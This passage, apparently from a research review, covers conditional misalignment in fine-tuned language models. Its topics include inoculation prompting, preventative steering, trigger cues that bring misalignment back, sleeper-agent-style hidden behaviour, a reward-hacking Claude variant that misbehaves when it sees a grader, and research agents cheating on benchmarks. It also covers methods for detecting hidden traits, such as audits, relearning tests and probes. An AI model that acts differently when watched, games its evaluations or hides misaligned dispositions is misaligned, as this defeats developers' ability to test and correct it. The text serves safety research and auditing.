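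This may be less of a problem for steering than for inoculation prompting. A user can't type an activation direction into a chat, so there is no exact equivalent of repeating the inoculation prompt. The model also doesn't seem to simply tie the evil to an unusual signal, because unrelated directions, like the placebo prompt in the inoculation experiments, barely protected it. In Grant and colleagues' tests, a random direction of the same strength left 98% of the evil in place, and a direction for flattery left 95%.

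But the weakness doesn't go away completely. When Grant and colleagues tested the defended models with a system prompt different from the one used in training, most of the remaining evil disappeared. So the evil the models had still learned was partly tied to the training prompt, with preventative steering as well as with inoculation. A developer who tested only under a new system prompt would see less of it than one who reused the training prompt.

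Other prompts could also nearly recreate the training conditions. The evil direction comes from a model's activations while it follows an instruction to be evil, so a request to play a villain probably shifts the activations in a similar way. For inoculation, the cue doesn't have to match exactly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, telling the model it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode increased misalignment, although none of these prompts contained the invented word from training. A fair test of preventative steering would need to include prompts that shift the activations much as the added direction does, even if they share no words with the training data.

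Like inoculation, Chen and colleagues' method requires the developer to name the trait in advance and write questions that bring it out. A sparse autoencoder relaxes this requirement somewhat. When Wang and colleagues compared feature activity using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activity rose most. But they needed a test of the bad behaviour to find out which of the 100 mattered. If the behaviour is as rare as the instructions in OpenAI's summaries, a developer might find a list of suspicious features but be unable to produce the behaviour often enough to tell which one to suppress.

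## Misalignment that returns under particular cues

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting both produced models that did well on ordinary questions but worse when a prompt resembled their training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when the input contains a cue related to the bad training data or the inoculation prompt. In experiments from April 2026, they tried mixing bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three produced models that did well on standard evaluations, which contain no such cue, but misbehaved when the prompt included one.

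Misalignment can depend on cues even before anyone applies a remedy. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code alone gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the questions look like coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data makes a model somewhat worse in general and much worse in contexts that resemble the data. The remedies reduce the general effect but don't fully remove the one tied to context.

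### Mixing bad data with good data

In a real training run, bad examples are usually a small part of a large mixture. To test whether the good examples cancel them out, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and helpful conversations mixed in various proportions. They asked the models the eight usual questions, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. That prompt contains no instruction to behave badly. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

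| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

The good data nearly eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, even when it was only a tenth of the mixture. It helped much less under the coding prompt, where GPT-4o was almost as misaligned with 20% insecure code as with 90%, and some misalignment appeared even with 5%. Putting the question inside the code of a web application also brought out misalignment. Saying that the user was a professional Python programmer had a milder effect.

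Some individual questions gave odd results that don't show up in the averages. When the user offered to grant the model a wish, for example, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the cue sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers checked this with six training runs at each of three proportions, and the difference was too large to be chance. A developer who removes some of the bad examples therefore can't assume that every kind of misbehaviour will become rarer.

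The topic of a question can also act as a cue. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes. Those for fish and seafood contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves with the baked cod, and the rest were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. When the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%. GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, so its misalignment was less confined to the cue.

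The GPT-4o model did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem. People often mention fishing without meaning to trigger anything, but a tester would probably think to try it only after seeing the recipes.

### Harmless training afterwards

A developer who has already trained a misaligned model can't change the original training mixture, and further training on good data may leave some misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate of misaligned answers was near zero on the standard questions and 0.41% under the coding prompt. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

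The 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and in the example the researchers examined most closely, the bad answers came from two of the eight questions. This is a much better result than mixing the data. It suggests that a developer who continues from a treated predecessor can use later training to remove most of the cue-dependent misalignment as well as the general kind, though some of the cue-dependent misalignment remained. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, as did DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, even after about 43,000 harmless examples.

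Later training may leave more misalignment in place when the model learned to misbehave through reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. The training prompts resembled ordinary chats, and misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. The cue in this case was agentic work, which companies increasingly want models to do.

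### Prompts that undo inoculation

The inoculation prompt can itself become a cue that brings misalignment back, and so can wording that resembles it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control from the original insecure-code experiments, in which models are trained on insecure code requested for a class. They then put the test questions inside a similar classroom request, which said that the answer "does not intentionally contain errors". Across seven training runs of GPT-4.1, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero, so the request alone wasn't responsible. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

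They also trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Several harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", later brought out misalignment. Prompts that encouraged the model to be politically incorrect had an especially strong effect. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a copy trained on secure code became misaligned under these harmless prompts. A company could easily write a similar prompt for its own product without knowing how the model had been trained.

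The strongest effect came from the data matching Hitler's biography, where the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked their names, models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculated models almost never did when there was no system prompt, except in the one training run where inoculation failed. When the inoculation prompt was restored, they did so nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

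All of these questions included an unusual formatting instruction from the training data, and without it the models behaved normally. The persona was therefore already confined to prompts with that instruction, and inoculation confined it further by adding a second cue. A user who supplied only one of the two cues would probably see nothing wrong.

Some of the other cues are harder to interpret. With the cue "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time and others never did. But the same cue also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so inoculation didn't create that trigger. The inoculation prompt is a clearer case of a trigger that inoculation created, because models without inoculation never claimed to be Hitler when given it.

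The increase in general misalignment was much smaller. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Models that had not been inoculated gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without a system prompt.

A different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, worked better. The persona disappeared in every run and returned only when the test prompt was very close in meaning to the inoculation prompt. Some prompts that didn't bring back the persona still increased misalignment, to as much as 13%. Dubiński and colleagues warn against generalising from either inoculation prompt because the two had such different effects.

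A more effective inoculation prompt may also be a stronger trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Joseph Bejjani, who trained a very small Llama model on risky financial advice. The prompts that best prevented misalignment in normal use also brought it out most strongly when he used them again, with an almost perfect correlation. If this holds for larger models, developers can't judge a prompt by how well the model behaves without it.

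### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained models on text that other models had written. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt. The prompt already explains those answers, so training should have less to change and might leave less conditional misalignment.

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues had models answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, under an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest help with everything else. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers or on another model's. They kept only answers that passed an arbitrary filter, such as containing no word that began with "a", because a model would have learned almost nothing from its own unfiltered answers. They ran a similar comparison with the insecure code for teaching. The table shows how often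 the trained models gave misaligned answers to the usual questions when given a cue. The cue was the exact inoculation prompt for the trivia models and the classroom request for the coding model.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
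| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

On-policy training clearly helped in three cases but hardly helped Qwen3-32B. For GPT-4.1, it also eliminated misalignment under two system prompts similar to the trivia prompt, one of which was a request for right answers.

The filter may be part of the reason. If a filter rejects most of what a model would naturally write, the answers that remain are unusual even for that model. In a separate Qwen experiment with a filter that let through more of its natural answers, the rates were 11.5% with another model's answers and 2.3% with its own. The researchers also sorted wrong answers from five models into five levels by how probable they were under the model being trained. With the most probable answers, conditional misalignment was 0.2% in DeepSeek and 2.7% in Qwen. At the fourth level, it was 8.7% and 15.8%. Conditional misalignment probably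 depends more on how natural the training text is for the model than on which model wrote it.

Training on reasoning may help too. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek on wrong trivia answers from Qwen, along with the reasoning Qwen wrote before each answer. That reasoning might note that the user wants an incorrect answer, which would explain the wrong answer much as an inoculation prompt does. Under the exact inoculation prompt, 3.1% of DeepSeek's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, compared with 18.4% in the earlier experiment without reasoning.

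However, most of that drop can't be due to the reasoning, because the rate was only 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the same training data. They suggest that the empty markers left in its place may have made a difference. This experiment also kept only answers of at least 20 words, whereas the earlier one kept only answers of up to eight. The fair comparison is between 6.3% and 3.1%, so the reasoning still roughly halved the rate.

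### Evidence from reinforcement learning

A reasonable objection is that these experiments are all small and use supervised fine-tuning, while the runs awaiting approval are huge and use reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues call their own experiments a toy setting. They also note that the remedies often lowered misalignment even when a cue was present, so the remedies may still be worth using.

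Anthropic's own results look much better. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's production reinforcement learning setup. They suggest this may be because the model trained on its own attempts and reasoned before acting. Reward hacking may also be less strongly linked to evil in the pretraining data than writing insecure code or impersonating Hitler is, so inoculation would have a weaker association to break. When Anthropic instead rewrote old attempts to include an inoculation prompt and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment came back, especially on tests of agents.

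But the company measured the 75% to 90% reduction in tests that left out the inoculation prompt. The result therefore shows that inoculation works in ordinary contexts at a realistic scale. It doesn't show what happens when something like the prompt appears in the model's context again.

A more recent experiment found conditional misalignment after reinforcement learning even without inoculation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things if the prompt said that it would be graded and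 a grader was clearly visible.

That cue is worrying for a developer who wants to continue training from the same weights, because grading is rare in ordinary conversation but present in every reinforcement learning environment. Training could therefore repeatedly put the successor in the context where its predecessor behaved worst.

### Conditionalization

If training under one prompt ties behaviour to that prompt, inoculation might look effective only because the tests use a different one. Riché and Warncke, whose concurrent work Dubiński and colleagues cite, call this conditionalization. They repeated seven experiments from the two original inoculation papers and added prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a sentence about how Venus spins.

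In one experiment, the training answers were both French and playful. Irrelevant prompts partly or fully kept the model from learning these traits. An inoculation prompt about playfulness also suppressed the French, which was supposed to stay. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of different wordings of the inoculation prompt, most of the French came back, with only a little more playfulness. With a single fixed wording, the model had apparently learned to associate everything in the data with that wording.

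Varying the wording worked less well for emergent misalignment, and it removed most of the protection when the training data was about reward hacking. With insecure code, misalignment fell significantly even without inoculation when the model was trained under its default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant". Some of the improvement that researchers credit to inoculation could therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing.

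Conditionalization does not explain all of inoculation's effect. When Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment with Spanish answers in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread further instead of suppressing them. The placebo prompts in the original inoculation experiments had also failed to protect the models. Riché and Warncke used fairly weak models with one training run per condition, and they could not determine how much of inoculation's effect is conditionalization. The share seems to vary a lot between experiments.

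They also found that some inoculation prompts are instructions to produce exactly what the training answers contain. The model can then fit the data almost perfectly by following the prompt, so it learns very little. This prevents misalignment, but it also keeps the model from learning any skill the developer wanted to teach with the same data.

### When clean examples strengthen the cue

Adding good data may not remove every trigger, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can also create a trigger where there was hardly one before. The title refers to homeopathy, whose practitioners claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

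They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes tasks in which the assistant games the stated grading criteria. In one task, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and says that a higher ratio of technical terms to total words will score better, and the assistant answers with just a string of keywords. Each of these bad examples had an inoculation prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples paired other tasks from the same collection with the original model's own answers and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

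When the model was trained on 970 bad examples and no clean ones, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt. Replacing 776 of the bad examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%, about the same as in the original model. Under a new prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention grading, it was 9.5%.

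The researchers tested each model at the point in training where its misalignment was highest, which inflates the rates slightly. But a model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% when tested the same way, so the timing of the test explains little of the rise to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each input contributes to a result. The inputs are the task (a request with grading criteria) and the cue (the inoculation prompt), and the result is the trait (misalignment).

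| Example | Task | Cue | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad training example | Present | Present | Present |
| Clean training example | Present | Absent | Absent |
| General question under the inoculation prompt | Absent | Present | To be predicted |

If all the training examples are bad, the task and the cue always appear together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait. The regression penalises large changes to the model. The researchers assume that the task is a much larger part of the input than the cue, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change. The regression therefore links the trait mostly to the task. A general question doesn't contain the task, so the model behaves well even when the cue is present.

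The clean examples rule out this explanation, because they contain the task without the trait. The regression then has to attribute the trait to the cue. The share of the trait that appears on a general question with the cue is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here *n_p* is the number of bad examples, *n_c* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the clean tasks are to the bad ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same kind). The penalty works like adding *a* examples with the task but not the trait and *c* examples with the cue but not the trait. Because the cue is the smaller input, *c* is much larger than *a*.

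With invented values of a = 10 and c = 100, the regression would divide the trait like this:

| Training data | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the cue (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad | 90% | 9% |
| 200 bad, 800 clean and of the same kind | 8% | 62% |
| 200 bad, 800 clean but unrelated | 87% | 9% |

For the second row, c/n_p is 100/200 = 0.5 and c/(a + q × n_c) is 100/810, or about 0.12. L is therefore 1/1.62, or about 62%. In the third row q is 0, so the last term is 100/10 = 10 and L is only 1/11.5. (The percentages in each row add up to less than 100% because the penalty keeps the regression from fitting the bad examples completely.)

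The experiments mostly fit this account. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean examples with general instructions, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 9.7%, and with school maths problems it was 6.0%. They also found the effect with quite different material, number sequences from a model instructed to speak German. They trained Qwen3-8B on these sequences, with the name Michael in every request, and the trained model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary number sequences without that name, it answered in German 72% of the time when the request included the name Michael, and never otherwise. When they removed the names from all the examples, the German disappeared.

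The regression can't explain why enough bad examples sometimes teach a trait without any clean data. The assumption that the cue is small also seems more natural for a single name than for a two-sentence inoculation prompt. The effect did not appear with risky financial advice, where bad examples alone already made the model misaligned. There, adding clean data removed the misalignment on ordinary prompts but not on prompts with the cue, much as in the mixing experiments with insecure code.

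The result comes from small models and mostly constructed datasets, but it casts doubt on a common way of checking data. A developer might train a small model on a suspicious batch alone, find no harm, and add the batch to a much larger collection. The test would not show what a model learns when the mixture also contains similar examples without the cue. Inoculation prompting could easily create such a mixture if the developer adds the prompt only to environments where it has found cheating and leaves similar environments unchanged.

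### Attempts to get rid of the cue

A developer could vary the wording of the inoculation prompt so that the model has no single phrase to use as a cue. Clarke and colleagues tried this with the risky financial advice. Without inoculation, 54.0% of the model's answers were misaligned. After training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the rate was 11.3% without the prompt but 53.4% with it. When they trained on 16 versions of the prompt instead of one, the rate without the prompt rose to 24.2%. Varying the wording therefore weakened the protection, as it had for Riché and Warncke, but it would let a standard evaluation detect more of the misalignment.

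Developers could also make the cue useless for telling bad examples from clean ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where data came from, though they haven't tested this. For inoculation, this could mean adding the same prompt to the clean examples. If the regression account is right, the prompt would then no longer identify the bad examples. But useful skills could also come to depend on the prompt, as the French did.

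Inoculation adapters replace the written prompt with a steering direction, which no user can type by accident. This removes the cue that the inoculation prompt introduced, but not cues that came from the training data, such as fish and Python templates.

Other researchers have used invented words, hoping that nobody would set off the trigger because nobody uses the word. But the model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* also reacted to prompts about a "sandbox" mode that didn't contain the invented word. It had evidently learned something of the word's meaning, and ordinary language could express much the same meaning. "Sandbox" is also a common term for the isolated computers on which companies run AI agents, so a prompt could easily mention one.

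Africa and Holmes included learned words in their comparison of inoculation prompts, but they measured only the narrow habit of cheating, and only under ordinary conditions. An invented word could reduce cheating under those conditions and still leave a cue that triggers misalignment, so a developer would have to test the model both with and without such cues.

Consistency training could target the model's response to the cue directly. After the main training, the developer would put the inoculation prompt back and teach the model to answer as it does without the prompt. This has an advantage over general harmless training because the model would practise behaving well in the context where it misbehaves. But the developer would have to choose which prompts to practise on. A model could learn to ignore "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and still react to a prompt that tells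 it never to adopt one. Adding that prompt would cover one more cue, but others could remain.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave maliciously only when a trigger is present. Dubiński and colleagues recount that this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Hubinger's team knew the trigger because they had planted it. A developer whose model became conditionally misaligned by accident may not know the trigger, and so may have no way to tell whether further training has removed the misalignment.

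## Tests that could tell removal from hiding

A developer that doesn't know the trigger can still look for one. It can also try to bring the trait back with a little training, examine the model's activations, give the model to outside investigators, or use evaluations that weren't used to design the remedy. All of these methods need a comparison with a model that never had the bad training.

### Searching for triggers

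The developer can start by restoring the inoculation prompt, then try paraphrases of it, the opposite instruction and prompts that resemble the training data. If the model never acquired the disposition, or the remedy removed it, its rate of misaligned answers should match the comparison model's under every prompt. If the disposition remains but only appears in certain contexts, some of these prompts should produce a higher rate.

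Choosing the prompts is hard because "You write secure code" can revive a trait that the developer suppressed with a prompt about malice. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tested whether a model's activations predict which prompts will revive a trait better than the prompts' wording does. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, each time with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then tried 18 system prompts. On average, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

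For each prompt, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the answer and measured how closely its direction matched that of the average activation over the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. When they used the similarity of the prompts' text instead, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51.

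The difference was larger for a harmless trait, writing in capitals. Activation similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity gave slightly negative ones. The candidate prompts included "Write like a royal herald", which shares no words with the inoculation prompt "You always capitalize your responses", and "Do not write in uppercase", which is also about capitalization. Text similarity would probably rank the second above the first, which is the wrong order.

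A developer could use this method to rank thousands of system prompts from real products, because the model only has to read each prompt, not answer it. The developer could then test the highest-ranked ones properly. But the evidence is correlational and comes from two traits in one family of models. The researchers also correlated similarity with the raw rate of misaligned answers, not with the excess over an untreated model. A prompt such as "You give bad advice" could therefore count as a strong trigger even if most models would obey it.

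The ranking also assumes that triggers resemble the inoculated examples. Some triggers come from accidental patterns elsewhere in the data, and *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for finding those. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, each meant to teach something different, and a model can learn from incidental differences between them. For example, Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language. About 85% of the uses of "elucidate" in its training data came from one collection of coding tasks.

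Their search tool, SURF, starts from a description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. One language model writes prompts from random combinations of features, such as "The query is in Russian", and another scores the responses. Features that appear in high-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. Most of the failures it found were systematic. When the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, failure rates generally stayed in the tens of percent.

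A second tool, TURF, starts from a failure, finds training examples with similar responses and counts the features their prompts share. Murray and colleagues also tested for causes by changing the training data. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because about 250 training examples corrected questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Removing these examples made models deny true facts less often, as did adding examples that answered questions with true premises in the same format. The effect of adding examples fits Clarke and colleagues' regression account, because the added examples contain the cue without the trait.

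A developer with a repaired model could apply the same idea before any failure appears, by listing the features that set the bad examples apart from the rest and testing each one. For the poisoned recipes, this would have suggested testing fish. However, SURF needs a description of the failure, and the experiments covered only single replies. TURF searches only supervised fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what a model learned from that data. A search that finds nothing rules out only the cues that were tested.

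### Trying to bring the trait back

A developer can also test the treated model without guessing a trigger, by fine-tuning it lightly on some of the old bad data and counting the training steps before misalignment appears. The developer then does the same with a model that never had the trait. The two should take about equally long if the treated model kept nothing from its bad training, but the treated model should become misaligned sooner if the remedy only hid the trait.

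Most of the evidence comes from research on unlearning, which is training intended to make a model forget particular information. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) made a small Llama model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 10% or 30% of them, and tested it on the others. Much of the missing knowledge came back, although the retraining data didn't contain it. Most of the models tested also recovered some of the knowledge after harmless retraining. Testing on facts left out of the retraining is a good precaution, because the model can't have just relearned them.

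*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an even faster return. After each of four edits meant to suppress a memorised secret, training directly on the secret restored it within one to three steps. But when the researchers fine-tuned an edited model on ordinary text from the same domain, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps. A developer who fine-tuned only on ordinary text would have concluded that the secret was gone. However, the step counts don't include a model that had never seen the secret, which might also learn one short secret quickly.

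*UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compared its treated models with the right control, a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. All the treated models relearned less than this control on handwritten digits and more on celebrity faces. These were single runs, but they suggest that success on one kind of data doesn't carry over to another.

The format of the retraining data may matter more than its topic. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), examples about other people in the original format restored forgotten information, while examples about the same people in a different format did not. An earlier benchmark had pointed to topic as the main factor, so a developer should vary both format and topic. Length can also distort the result, as Rao and colleagues found with financial advice.

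Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why behaviours return. Let s be the probability that a model shows some behaviour. Reduced to the choice of a single word, their equation says that a small training step changes s by an amount proportional to:

s × (1 − s) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force is larger when the training data favours words typical of the behaviour over words typical of its absence. The rebound force pushes the model away from whichever behaviour currently dominates. The theory predicts that this push is stronger if the earlier training data had little variety, so a treatment with a narrow set of good answers may be easier to reverse.

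Because of the factor s × (1 − s), relearning speed depends on how often a model misbehaves at the start, which can make relearning tests misleading. Suppose the control model misbehaves 0.01% of the time and the treated model 0.1% of the time. If the two forces add up to the same constant in both models, the treated model reaches 10% in about a third fewer steps just because it started higher. An ordinary test with 800 answers would often find no misbehaviour in either model, so the developer might not know that the starting rates differed.

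Huang and colleagues also predict that a model previously trained on a behaviour can relearn it faster than one that wasn't, even if both start out showing it at the same rate. Earlier training can change which words the model associates with the behaviour, so the same data later pushes the model towards it more strongly. This can happen even when the model looks almost unchanged. They report faster relearning in experiments on safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of text.

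A fast return therefore shows that the earlier training left something behind, but not that the model would misbehave in any context today. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects similarly that fine-tuning produces a new model and so doesn't examine the original one. In its experiments, changing only the prompt to stress words connected with the forgotten facts recovered about twice as much as sampling varied answers did. The objection is a good one for decisions about releasing a finished model, but it matters less to a developer who plans to continue training from the same weights.

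### Looking inside the model

If training only taught a model not to show a trait, the trait may still be visible in its activations. A developer can measure how active the persona direction or feature is on ordinary questions and on suspected triggers, then compare the results with those from a model that never had the bad training. The two models' values should match if the trait was removed, but the first model's should be higher when the trigger is present if the trait was only confined to it.

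Wang and colleagues did part of this with GPT-4o. After they retrained a model that had learned from insecure code on correct health advice, it gave almost no misaligned answers on their main test. Its toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level. In the experiments with the memorised secret, a probe still detected the secret perfectly after the edit had suppressed it. Internal measurements can evidently detect traces that ordinary questions miss.

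They may also give some warning of how easily a trait will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible supposedly forgotten knowledge still was in various models before any retraining. Models with higher scores recovered more of it, in fewer retraining steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of steps. If a similar score worked for misalignment, a developer could compare many checkpoints without retraining each one.

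A normal reading is weaker evidence than an abnormal one. Because several features can contribute to misalignment, a low reading on the toxic persona feature doesn't show that the others are low too. Some internal signs are also unreliable. Earlier work had reported an abrupt change in the direction of the weight updates when a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a change the first time they trained a model on bad advice, but not when they realigned it and trained it on bad advice again. An abnormal reading can also mislead, since a model may represent a villain in order to recognise one.

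### Estimating failures too rare to see

Steering can also help measure behaviour. The method in Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, uses a steered copy of the model that misbehaves often to estimate how often the original does. It corrects for the steering by giving each answer a weight:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

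Here x is an answer from the steered copy, and h(x) is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that answer with probability p(x), and the steered copy gives it with probability q(x).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the steered copy gives one in half of its attempts. In the simplest case, steering makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, so each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy would be harmful, and their weights, averaged over all 500 answers, would give 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

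In practice, the factor varies between answers, and a few very large weights can make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the copy close to the original. They blend the two models' predictions and can switch back to the original model after the opening words of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

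Ordinary tests miss a lot of rare behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when each was sampled 10,000 times. A reviewer could use estimates like these to tell a disposition that the remedy only reduced from one that is back at the baseline, even if both rates are far below what a normal test can detect under the 3/n bound.

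However, each estimate applies to only one question, and a small change in wording can change it greatly. Phi-4, another small model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues could use estimates from some questions to forecast the worst results on others, but all of these came from the same pool of questions and paraphrases, so the method can't find a trigger outside that pool.

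The estimate also depends on the steering. If the direction brings out crude villainy but the real fault is subtle sabotage, the copy may produce no examples of the sabotage, and the estimate will be too low. The judge can also miss subtle harm. The experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and the only kinds of misalignment they tested were flattery and made-up facts. The results are little evidence yet about long tasks.

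### Blind audits

People who design a remedy know which fault they meant to fix, and may look only for that one. In a blind audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what is wrong with it. When someone has planted the fault, the audit also measures how good the investigators are.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing exercise. They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training, then gave it to four teams who didn't know the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams found the objective by using sparse autoencoders, searching the training data and trying to provoke bad behaviour. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

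Even taken at face value, a 75% success rate leaves considerable doubt after a clean audit. Suppose 100 of 200 repaired models have a hidden fault, and auditors catch 75 of them with no false alarms. Of the 125 models that pass, 25 still have a fault. That is 20%, down from 50% before the audit, but hardly low enough by itself to approve an expensive training run.

A planted objective may also be easier or harder to find than misalignment that a remedy has confined to an unknown trigger. To measure how often auditors find the latter, a developer could plant several kinds of conditional misalignment, apply the remedy, and mix the treated models with others that were never misaligned. If auditors who had found the misalignment in untreated models could no longer tell the two groups apart, that would be fairly good evidence of removal. The developer could also use the models that were never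 misaligned to measure how often auditors report faults that don't exist.

A model may perform differently because it is being audited. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses audits to study one version of this problem, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

### Evaluations the designers never used

If a developer adjusts a remedy until the model passes a set of tests, the model may behave well only on those tests. A held-out evaluation, which the developer never used while designing the remedy, can detect this. If the remedy changed the model's behaviour in general, the model should do better on the held-out evaluation too.

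AI agents designed the training methods in the biggest recent trial of this idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They tried each method for about 30 minutes on a small open model and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

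The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 40% to 91% would therefore close 0.51/0.60, or 85%, of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

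The agents never saw the held-out benchmark. For all ten faults, the method that scored highest on the other benchmarks also beat the untreated model on this one. The researchers then took the leading methods for each fault and chose the one with the best held-out score for further testing. Because the held-out benchmark was no longer an independent test after that choice, they tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations of up to five turns. The treated models did better than the untreated ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

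Another experiment supports using varied tests, because when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Hiding the final tests from the agents also helped, because some of them cheated. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the 39 attempts became a method that the study reported.

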